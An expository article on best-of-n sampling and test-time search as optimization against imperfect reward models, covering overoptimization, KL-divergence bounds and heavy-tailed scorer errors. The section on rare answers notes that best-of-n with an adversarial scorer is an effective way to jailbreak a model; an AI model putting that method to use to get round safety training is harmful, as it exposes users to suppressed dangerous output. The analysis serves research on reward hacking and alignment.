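# Best-of-n sampling and test-time search as optimization pressure on imperfect scorers

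## Choosing among many answers at test time

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a sampler randomly picks one according to those probabilities. The same prompt therefore usually gives a different answer each time, and some answers are better than others. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by drawing n answers, scoring each one, and returning the one with the highest score. It is a form of test-time scaling (also called inference-time scaling), a group of methods that improve a trained model's results by using more computation on each request, without further training.

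The weak point is the score. A company can't ask a careful expert to read 64 answers to every question its users type, so it ranks them with an automated scorer, such as another model, a set of software tests, or a prompt that asks a language model for a grade. These scorers are right often enough to be useful, but they also make mistakes, and searching for the highest score will turn up answers that were scored highly by mistake as well as answers that deserve their scores.

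### One prompt, four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. (Cold speeds up the recrystallization of starch, which makes the crumb firm.) With n = 4, the system runs the prompt four times, and no answer depends on the others. A second model gives each answer a number, and the system returns the answer with the largest. The figures here are invented:

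| Answer, in the order drawn | Score the system uses | Mark from a careful expert, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct but vague | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2. Correct, explains the starch | 1.6 | 9 |
| 3. Mostly about freezing bread | −0.3 | 2 |
| 4. Long and polished, blames dry air, cites a study that does not exist | 2.1 | 3 |

With n = 1, there is no selection and the user gets answer 1. With n = 2 or n = 3, the user gets answer 2, which is better. With n = 4, the user gets answer 4, which has the highest score of the four but is worse than answer 1.

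The model that supplies the candidates, before any selection, is the *reference model*. The middle column is the *proxy reward*, the score actually used for selection, and the right-hand column is the *true reward*, the quality that people want. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write these as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\hat r$ and $r^*$. In that notation best-of-n draws $y_1,\dots,y_n$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and returns

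$$\hat y_n = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} \hat r(y).$$

The formula does not include the true reward. In the bread example, as n goes from 1 to 4, the returned answer's proxy reward is 0.9, 1.6, 1.6 and 2.1, while its true reward is 6, 9, 9 and 3. *Overoptimization* is selection so strong that true reward falls while proxy reward still rises, and the *hacking threshold* is the selection strength at which true reward peaks. The example is made up, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but experiments with real reward models have found the same rise and fall in true reward.

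### Why this counts as optimization

Choosing among many answers at test time is a form of optimization even though it changes no weights in the model, because it shifts the distribution of answers that reach the user toward higher proxy reward. The reference model produces an answer in its top 1% by proxy reward 1% of the time. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever at least one of its n draws is in the top 1%, which has probability $1 - 0.99^n$. This probability is about 15% for n = 16, 47% for n = 64 and 92% for n = 256. Someone who saw only the outputs of the best-of-256 system could reasonably mistake it for a different model that had been trained to score well.

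Best-of-n sampling took its present form in OpenAI's work on summarization in 2020 and on WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, in 2021. It can outperform training against the same kind of score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that the best-of-64 version of WebGPT outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could browse many more websites over 64 attempts. Even best-of-4 significantly improved human preference ratings.

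n is an unusually convenient control on optimization strength because an operator can change it from one request to the next. At n = 1 there is no selection, and each increase pushes the output further toward answers the scorer rates highly. OpenAI measures this push with the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the reference model (here in nats). For best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n.

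### Reward models, verifiers and judges

*Scorer* is the general word for whatever ranks or accepts the candidates. The kind in the bread example is a *reward model*: a model trained, usually on pairwise human preferences, to give an answer a numerical score. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the one they like better, and training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the other's. The usual recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b depends only on the difference in score:

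$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b))}}.$$

A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself, but the half-point gap between answers 4 and 2 amounts to a prediction that people would choose the polished wrong answer over the correct one about 62% of the time. That prediction might be accurate, since annotators in a hurry also like polish. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training models with human feedback, describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model is learned from data that itself captures only part of what people want.

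A *verifier* accepts or rejects an answer. Examples include unit tests for programs, proof checkers for formal mathematics, and classifiers trained to recognize correct solutions. The literature uses the term loosely; *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, applies it to scorers that assign a number to an answer or to the whole record of an agent's run. A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Judges are attractive mostly because they take less work to set up. Trained scorers need labelled data and their own training run, as *STEC* (2026) points out, whereas anyone can prompt an existing model.

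True reward is harder to define than any of these. In a mathematics contest, it can simply be whether the final answer is correct. For an essay or a piece of advice, Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists, because nobody observes one directly and the training data contain only comparisons. They prefer to measure the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats one from a baseline model, with ties counting half. Experimenters often use the score from a larger "gold" reward model as the true reward, which makes it measurable but leaves the gold model's own errors undetected.

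The general warning about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version is more statistical and closer to the problem with best-of-n. He wrote that a regularity that holds while people only observe it tends to collapse once they use it for control. Length and polish, for example, may well correlate with quality across most of a model's answers. A reward model that has learned this correlation will score most answers accurately, but the correlation can still fail among the few highest-scoring answers, which are the ones best-of-n returns.

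A second idea, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why oil companies kept earning low returns on offshore leases. An oil field is worth about the same to every bidder, but no bidder knows how much. Suppose it is worth $10 million, and the companies' estimates range from $5 million to $20 million and are right on average. The company with the $20 million estimate bids the most, wins, and overpays. The problem gets worse with more bidders, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of a few. Selecting among candidate answers has the same problem. Even if a scorer's errors average out to zero over all answers, the answer with the top score is more likely than most to have had an error in its favor. But answers, unlike bids on a single oil field, differ in real quality,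 so the top-scoring answer may still be the best one available. The curse by itself only means that its score tends to overstate its quality. Sensible bidders respond by bidding below their estimate. The counterpart in test-time selection is *hedging*, which means deliberately selecting less hard than one would to maximize the proxy reward.

### Parallel, guided and serial methods

Best-of-n is a *parallel* method: it draws many complete answers independently and settles on one at the end. The choice does not need a reward model. A majority vote returns the most common final answer, and a programming system can run each candidate on a few test cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split the success rate of any such method into two factors:

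$$P(\text{correct submission}) = P(\text{some candidate is correct}) \times P(\text{correct submission} \mid \text{some candidate is correct}).$$

The first factor is called *coverage*, though theoretical papers use the word more broadly, for how much probability the reference model gives to good answers. Extra samples can only raise coverage. The second factor depends on the scorer, and extra samples can lower it, because every new candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to outscore the right one. On a hard problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand tries, it takes about 700 draws to get even odds of at least one correct answer, and the scorer then has to pick that answer out of the 700. Once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation, which is why *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026)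 describes parallel methods as reaching a plateau under practical budgets.

*Guided search* uses the scorer before the answers are finished. The system generates several possible first steps of a solution, scores them, keeps the most promising, extends those by another step, and repeats. The scorer is often a process reward model, which grades intermediate steps, unlike an outcome reward model, which grades only finished answers. Searching deeper strengthens selection much as increasing n does. If the system keeps 4 of 16 partial solutions at each of ten steps, the final solutions have passed ten rounds of selection. A scoring error at step two can make the system discard a sound line of reasoning before it is developed.

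*Serial* methods put the extra computation into one line of work, as longer reasoning or repeated revision. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace working through the task step by step. A longer trace can add selection pressure even though there is often no outside scorer when the model runs, partly because of how the model was trained. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, was trained with a checker that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no reward for the trace itself. Through this training, the model learned to backtrack and correct itself. A longer trace leaves room for more attempts and self-checks, and so for more selection among lines of thought, by standards that the checker shaped. This pressure is indirect and much harder to measure than n.

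Revision is another explicit form of selection, in which the model writes an answer, criticizes it, and rewrites it. Some of the methods that *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) surveys also feed in the results of running the code or using outside tools. Rewriting can spoil a good answer. Yang and colleagues give the change in accuracy as $(1-p)r - pd$, where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d is the share of right answers that it breaks. A model that is right 90% of the time gains only if r is more than nine times d.

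### Selection in current systems

Developers can now control serial scaling with a setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from July 2026, came with five or six levels of reasoning effort per model, and its "Ultra" mode combines long reasoning with parallel work by four subagents, according to Raschka. *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, which shows the results of one drawing prompt at each level, lists 1,906 output tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-6 Astra at low effort and 12,638 at maximum. A higher setting doesn't always produce more tokens, since GPT-5.6 Terra used ten fewer at medium than at low. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a November 2026 benchmark report by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's model at maximum effort took about 44 minutes per task and produced 275 million output tokens over the whole set of tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models.

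Sriraman and Block note that training a model to reason at length also relies on parallel sampling, which draws many answers to the same problem to estimate the reward signal. At test time, parallel sampling remains a common way to get more out of cheaper models, and Yang and colleagues tested it on five of them in October 2026. On 100 programming problems per model, drawing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples fixed 31 failures and caused no new ones. Drawing three programs and asking the same model to pick one did 8.6 percentage points worse than a single attempt.

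Most of that loss came from a failure in the judging stage rather than from overoptimization. The judge often returned no usable choice, so the system submitted nothing. When the researchers added a fallback that kept the first available program in those cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points. The choice of scorer still mattered. From the same pools of candidates, selecting with the public examples yielded 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 for the judge as first run and 437 for the judge with the fallback. Selection is harder for agents because their actions can change the environment, so a system can't always run a task four times and discard three of the results. In the agent tests, the models compared plans and carried out only one.

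### Whether a cap is enough

RLHF Book states that "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." Even if this is true, one can stop before the breaking point by capping n, the depth of the search or the length of the reasoning. Sriraman and Block give this remedy some theoretical support. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate if the reward model mostly agrees with the true reward on pairs of typical answers and the reference model is good enough. A large n can still lead to reward hacking under the same conditions, so they also propose a variant whose guarantee does not decay as n grows.

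A good cap on n is hard to choose because the best n depends on where true reward peaks, and the system can measure only the proxy reward, which keeps rising past that point. If the cap is too low, the system misses good answers, and if it is too high, the system selects answers that the scorer overrates. Does a cap on selection strength keep most of the benefit and avoid the harm, and can anyone set it well without access to the true reward?

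## How far best-of-n moves a model from its usual outputs

A cap on selection needs a unit, and n is a poor one, because sixteen draws can change a model's behavior a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another. The usual unit comes from the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence in full). Take an answer that the selecting system returns, and ask how many times more probable it is under that system than under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

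$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}\left[\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_n$ is the distribution of answers that best-of-n returns. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. At zero nats, selection has changed nothing. At one nat, the returned answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were before.

### Deriving the formula

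Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so one can replace each score with its percentile u, the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Drawing one answer from the reference model then amounts to drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the answers have u below 0.1 and half have u below 0.5. This assumes that no single answer makes up a noticeable share of the model's outputs. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the assumption standard and think it loses little generality, but it can fail badly for short factual answers.

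With n independent draws, the largest percentile is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, $n u^{n-1}$. The reference model's density is 1 everywhere, so $n u^{n-1}$ is also the ratio inside the logarithm, and

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

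(The last integral equals −1/n, by integration by parts.) Nothing about the model, the prompt or the scorer remains in the result.

| n | KL by the formula, in nats | Average percentile of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

A simpler rule helps explain the size of these numbers. Suppose a system keeps drawing until it gets an answer in the top 1/n by score. Every answer in that slice becomes exactly n times as probable, so the KL divergence is log n. Best-of-n does nearly the same thing, but about 37% of the time none of its n draws lands in the top 1/n and it returns a lower-scoring answer, so its KL divergence is almost one nat less than log n.

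Divergence from the model's usual outputs grows slowly with n because nats measure changes in probability on a logarithmic scale. Doubling n doubles the sampling compute and adds at most 0.69 nats. In 2022 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per request, so OpenAI considered the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

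### Why the formula is only a ceiling

For several years researchers used log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n's outputs and the model's usual outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. Their simplest example has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and a scorer that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the other output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. By n = 16 the true value has leveled off just under log 2, or 0.69 nats, because best-of-n almost always returns the preferred output. The formula gives 1.84 at that point and keeps growing, reaching 5.9 at n = 1,000.

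The reason is easiest to see if we picture the sampler drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and returning the answer at that position in a list sorted from lowest to highest score. Best-of-n draws n such numbers and uses the largest. The formula is exact for the numbers themselves. But if a wide range of numbers leads to the same answer, someone who sees only the answer has less information for distinguishing best-of-n from ordinary sampling. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) turns this observation into a proof using the data-processing inequality, the rule that passing two distributions through the same channel cannot make them easier to distinguish. The proof also covers scorers that give different answers the same score, which the original argument excluded.

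Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ if no answer has probability above δ. For an essay whose most likely version has probability one in a billion, that is at most about 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. But for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose at around 20 draws from Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google.

The KL divergence can also rise in steps as n grows. In one of their constructed cases, the best of five possible outputs has probability one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. With around 100 draws, the system almost always returns the second-best output, and the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats. It climbs toward 9.2 only as n passes 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. An operator who looked at the flat stretch might conclude that raising n further was harmless, when it would eventually replace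 nearly every answer with the rare output.

To track such behavior, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on ε, the reference model's probability for the answer actually returned. Write q for $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the chance that this answer comes up at least once in n draws, and $K_n$ for the value that the old formula gives. The estimate is then

$$q\,\log\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\left[K_n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right].$$

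When nε is tiny, the new formula reduces to the old one. When nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε), which no longer depends on n. They conjecture that, on average, the new formula never understates the true distance. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. Published comparisons that relied on the old formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved the model, and so made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was.

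The win rate has a ceiling too. If we draw n + 1 answers from the reference model, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n therefore wins with probability n/(n+1), the average percentile in the table above. Ties can only lower this. In the two-output example, the win rate stops at 75% because the opponent also produces the preferred output half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. These wins are based on the scorer's ranking, so careful readers could still prefer the reference model's usual answers even at n = 16, where the win rate is 94%.

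### The most proxy reward for a given distance

Best-of-n is one way to trade distance for score, and theory supplies the best possible trade to compare it with. Suppose an operator charges a price of 1/β for each nat and maximizes what remains of the proxy reward. For any distribution π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta), \qquad \pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta \hat r(y)}}{Z},$$

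where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities $\pi_\beta$ sum to one. The term with log Z is the same for every π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi_\beta$ and nowhere else. This is the *exponentially tilted distribution*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for it. Nobody can sample from it directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, although Khalaf and colleagues get within about 0.007 nats, for evenly distributed scores, by drawing n at random.

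Mroueh shows that if scores under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit rises more slowly as KL grows. At the KL divergence of best-of-100, it is 2.69σ. The expected maximum of 100 normal scores is 2.51σ above the mean, so best-of-100 achieves most of the possible gain.

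Best-of-n comes even closer to the optimum if the goal is the win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, replaced the raw score with its percentile u and found that the optimal distribution weights each answer by $e^{cu}$ for some constant c. Their formulas give the optimum a win rate of 67.6% at the same distance as best-of-2, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the distance of best-of-4, the optimum has a win rate of 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4, and the gap keeps shrinking as n grows.

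Best-of-n is exactly an exponential tilt by the logarithm of an answer's score percentile $u$, because its weight $n u^{n-1}$ equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$. It is therefore the ideal policy for someone who values the logarithm of the percentile, so that moving from the 25th percentile to the 50th is worth as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-n matches a tilt of the raw score only when the scores have a hard maximum and an exponential tail below it. There is no reason to expect such scores from real reward models. A tilt of the raw score strongly favors an answer that scores far above the rest, while best-of-n ignores the margin.

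Best-of-n can still come close to the tilted distribution. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, studied a toy model that draws each token independently, with a reward that adds up token by token. In this setting, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution goes to zero as answers get longer and n grows exponentially with their length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on the ones just before it, provided the reward still decomposes into local pieces. Both results concern very large n, since a budget of 0.1 nats per token on a 100-token answer already requires about 22,000 draws. The total divergence can also grow even as the divergence per token goes to zero.

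Numerical checks at ordinary sizes are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues randomly generated models and rewards and found that, with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the two distributions were within 0.01 nats of each other for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats, though 0.5 nats would be a quarter to half of a total of one or two nats.

Mroueh also gives a bound for finite n, but it is weaker than it looks. For scores between −M and M it is

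$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,\beta M\,\frac{e^{2\beta M}-1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound on the gap grows with n, despite the $\sqrt n$ in its denominator. A tilt of strength β can move the model at most 2βM nats, so matching a distance of log n requires $e^{2\beta M}$ to be at least n, and the numerator then grows faster than the denominator. The numerical checks are better evidence of closeness than this bound.

A smoothed version of best-of-n comes closer to the tilt by design. It draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$. At β = 0 this is the reference model, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining gap to the tilted distribution by $\sinh^2(\beta/2)/n$, which is 0.09 nats for β = 2 and n = 16. The bound grows quickly with β, so strong tilts need many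 more draws to keep it small.

Smoothing also changes what n does. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the distance from the reference model is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta R}},$$

where R is the largest possible score and the smallest is zero. With β fixed, this approaches βR however many answers the system draws, whereas the distance of ordinary best-of-n can keep growing. For very large β the expression becomes log n, slightly looser than the earlier formula. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) tightens the result by taking into account how common high-scoring answers are, and proves that the smoothed system is always closer to the reference model than the full tilt is.

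### A limit on rare answers

Averages do not rule out rare disasters, but best-of-n comes with a separate guarantee about those. Let A be any set of answers, such as those containing working instructions for a poison, and let p be the probability that one draw from the reference model lands in A. The system can return an answer from A only if at least one of the n draws lands there. Hence

$$\Pr(\text{returned answer is in } A) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

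The same limit follows from the percentile calculation, where the weight $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n. No answer can become more than n times as probable as it was. The argument uses no property of the scorer, so it holds for a broken or even a malicious one. In the worst case, when the scorer ranks everything in A above everything else, the probability equals $1-(1-p)^n$ exactly:

| Probability of A in one draw | Worst case, n = 4 | Worst case, n = 100 | Worst case, n = 10,000 |
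|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 63% | nearly 100% |

At small n this is a strong guarantee. Best-of-n never does anything the reference model never does, and something the model does once in a million requests remains very rare. The guarantee weakens in proportion to n, and once n reaches 1/p, the bound np equals 1 and rules nothing out. Attackers exploit this, and Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with an adversarial scorer is an effective way to jailbreak a model, meaning to get it to produce what its safety training suppresses.

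Using the bound also requires knowing p, the probability that a single draw is bad. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million draws with no bad ones. The value of p also depends on the prompt, which a hostile user can choose.

The limit applies to good answers as well. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 tries, best-of-16 returns one at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect scorer. This is one reason Sriraman and Block judge a reference model by its coverage, which here means how often a better model gives an answer that it is more than M times as likely to produce as the reference model is. If this happens often, best-of-n with a small n cannot reproduce the better model's performance.

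### Distance is not harm

Developers care about the KL divergence because a model that has moved only a little should have kept most of its abilities. There is some evidence for this. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-8 reached a high win rate while hardly changing the average length of answers, and that models trained by other methods to a similar win rate had changed more. But length is only one side effect, and the KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change was for the better. In the two-output example, it is the same whether the scorer prefers the correct output or the wrong one.

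A small distance can therefore hide a serious change. If 10% of a model's answers contain a dangerous error that the scorer rates highly, best-of-4 can raise that share to 34% while moving the model no more than 0.64 nats. Methods without the np limit can produce much larger changes at the same distance. If the original model produces answers from some set one time in a million, a trained model could produce them 6% of the time and still be only 0.64 nats away, whereas best-of-4 could produce them at most four times in a million. This makes it risky to apply a KL budget set for one method to another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a separate reason for caution, finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. Averaging over prompts also hides changes, since a system that moves six nats on one prompt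 in a hundred and not at all on the others has an average of 0.06.

Best-of-n can move a model far from its usual outputs without doing harm. Suppose a model has 10,000 equally likely and equally good ways of wording an answer, and the selection rule always picks the sampled wording that comes first alphabetically. As the number of samples grows, the KL divergence from the model's usual outputs approaches 9.2 nats, but the answers remain equally good.

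The distance best-of-n moves a model from its usual outputs limits how much quality can fall, but only loosely. Mroueh's bound on total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers, implies that best-of-4 can lower average quality by at most 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The limit is 7.8 points for best-of-16 and 9.5 for best-of-100. How much quality a real system loses within these limits depends on the scorer's mistakes, particularly whether they are concentrated among the answers it ranks highest. KL divergence cannot reveal this because, according to Khalaf and colleagues, it keeps rising past the hacking threshold, as the proxy reward does.

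## Why harder selection can make the chosen answer worse

The simplest model of a scorer's mistakes treats them as noise added to the true reward. Let X be an answer's true reward and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward has an expected proxy reward of 3.55 and an expected true reward of 1.77, so half of the apparent gain comes from the scorer's error.

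| n | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Expected true reward with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and quality widens with n, as the winner's curse would suggest, but the true reward never stops rising. Gao and colleagues give the general formula. For an answer with score s,

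$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

This is exact if X and Z are both normal, and nearly exact if X is normal and Z stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real quality, which is one half in the table. If the noise had nine times the variance of quality, the fraction would be one tenth, and best-of-100 would have a proxy reward of 7.9 but a true reward of only 0.8. But the fraction is always positive, so higher-scoring answers are always better on average, and drawing more answers always helps. Gao and colleagues had measured true reward falling under strong selection, so they concluded that something other than this kind of noise must be contributing.

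Further gains require more and more samples. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and approaches that bound for large n. In the table, going from 100 draws to 10,000 adds less than one point of true reward.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n never gets worse as n grows if the noise is independent of quality and the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal, logistic and Laplace noise all have this shape. For any other shape of noise, there is some mix of good and bad answers for which expected quality falls as the score rises over part of its range.

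### One bad answer in a thousand

A decline is easy to produce if the errors favor bad answers. Suppose honest answers have standard normal quality and the scorer measures them exactly. One answer in 1,000 has quality −3 but always gets the highest score. All n draws are honest with probability $0.999^n$, so the expected true reward is

$$0.999^n M_n - 3\left(1-0.999^n\right),$$

where $M_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

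| n | Chance that a bad answer wins | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | −3.0 |

The true reward peaks at around n = 70. A little past n = 700, the system does worse than it would by returning a random answer.

Extra draws eventually lower the expected true reward because the gain from each one shrinks quickly while the expected loss barely changes. At n = 10, one more draw adds about 0.047 through better honest answers and subtracts about 0.0045 through the chance of a first bad one. At n = 100, the gain is only about 0.003, because a new honest answer rarely beats the best of 100, but the expected loss is still about 0.005.

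This scorer does very well by the usual standards, preferring the better of two random answers 99.8% of the time. Someone who tested it only up to n = 50 would also see steady improvement. More generally, Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if two scorers differ only in how good their top-scoring fraction δ of answers is, their results at a given n can differ by at most nδ times the full range of quality. Problems in the top thousandth are therefore almost undetectable at n = 10, and no test with a limited number of draws can guarantee that larger n is safe.

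### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors that are independent of quality can also undo the benefits of selection if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example.

To see why the tail matters, suppose half of all answers are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The score is quality plus noise. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer with a particular score is good:

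| Noise | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 98.9% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

A good answer needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. With normal noise, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With the heavy-tailed noise, it is only 1.5 times as likely. At a score of 100 with the heavy-tailed noise, nearly all of the score is error whether the answer is good or bad, so the score barely helps to tell which it is.

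Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. They assume that error and quality are independent, that average quality is finite, and that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, with a tail substantially heavier than that of quality. Under these assumptions, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" refers to this loss of the whole benefit of selection. In the limit, accepted answers are on average no better or worse than random ones, whereas in the one-in-1,000 example the chosen answer is worse.

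Harder selection can keep improving the chosen answer when the error has a light tail. If that tail falls off faster than any exponential, and quality is independent of the error and has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. Gui, Shao and colleagues find a similar division for best-of-n when quality has a maximum. As n grows, average quality approaches that maximum under normal noise, levels off below it under Laplace noise, and returns to the average for unselected answers under heavy-tailed noise. This return can take many draws. In their simulations with up to 512 draws, true reward eventually fell for all four of the heaviest-tailed error distributions, at every level of correlation between score and quality. With a much milder heavy tail (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), it was still rising at n = 512.

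Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't assume independence. If proxy rewards under the reference model have a heavy tail, some other model has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a model produces answers with a very high score t, but only a small fraction of the time, in proportion to 1/t. The theorem only shows that such models exist, and training might not find them. Best-of-n with a modest n can't reproduce them, because it never makes an answer more than n times as probable as it is under the reference model.

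The same paper looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The paper also reports an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A model that returned the best of these sequences 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original model and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. A test on random tokens was ambiguous. Together, these results are some evidence against heavy tails in those models, but a sample of 16,000 answers is too small to show much about events that happen once in 100,000.

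A light tail also does not guarantee that best-of-n will avoid a decline in true reward. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so squashing them into the range from 0 to 1 while preserving their order would not change any choice. The squashed scores would have no heavy tail, but any decline in true reward would be the same.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models are light-tailed, errors independent of quality should not make true reward fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because features that make a reward model score an answer too highly may also make the answer worse. Gao and colleagues had similarly expected most of the decline to come from correlations that hold in the reward model's training data but fail outside it, such as the one between length and quality.

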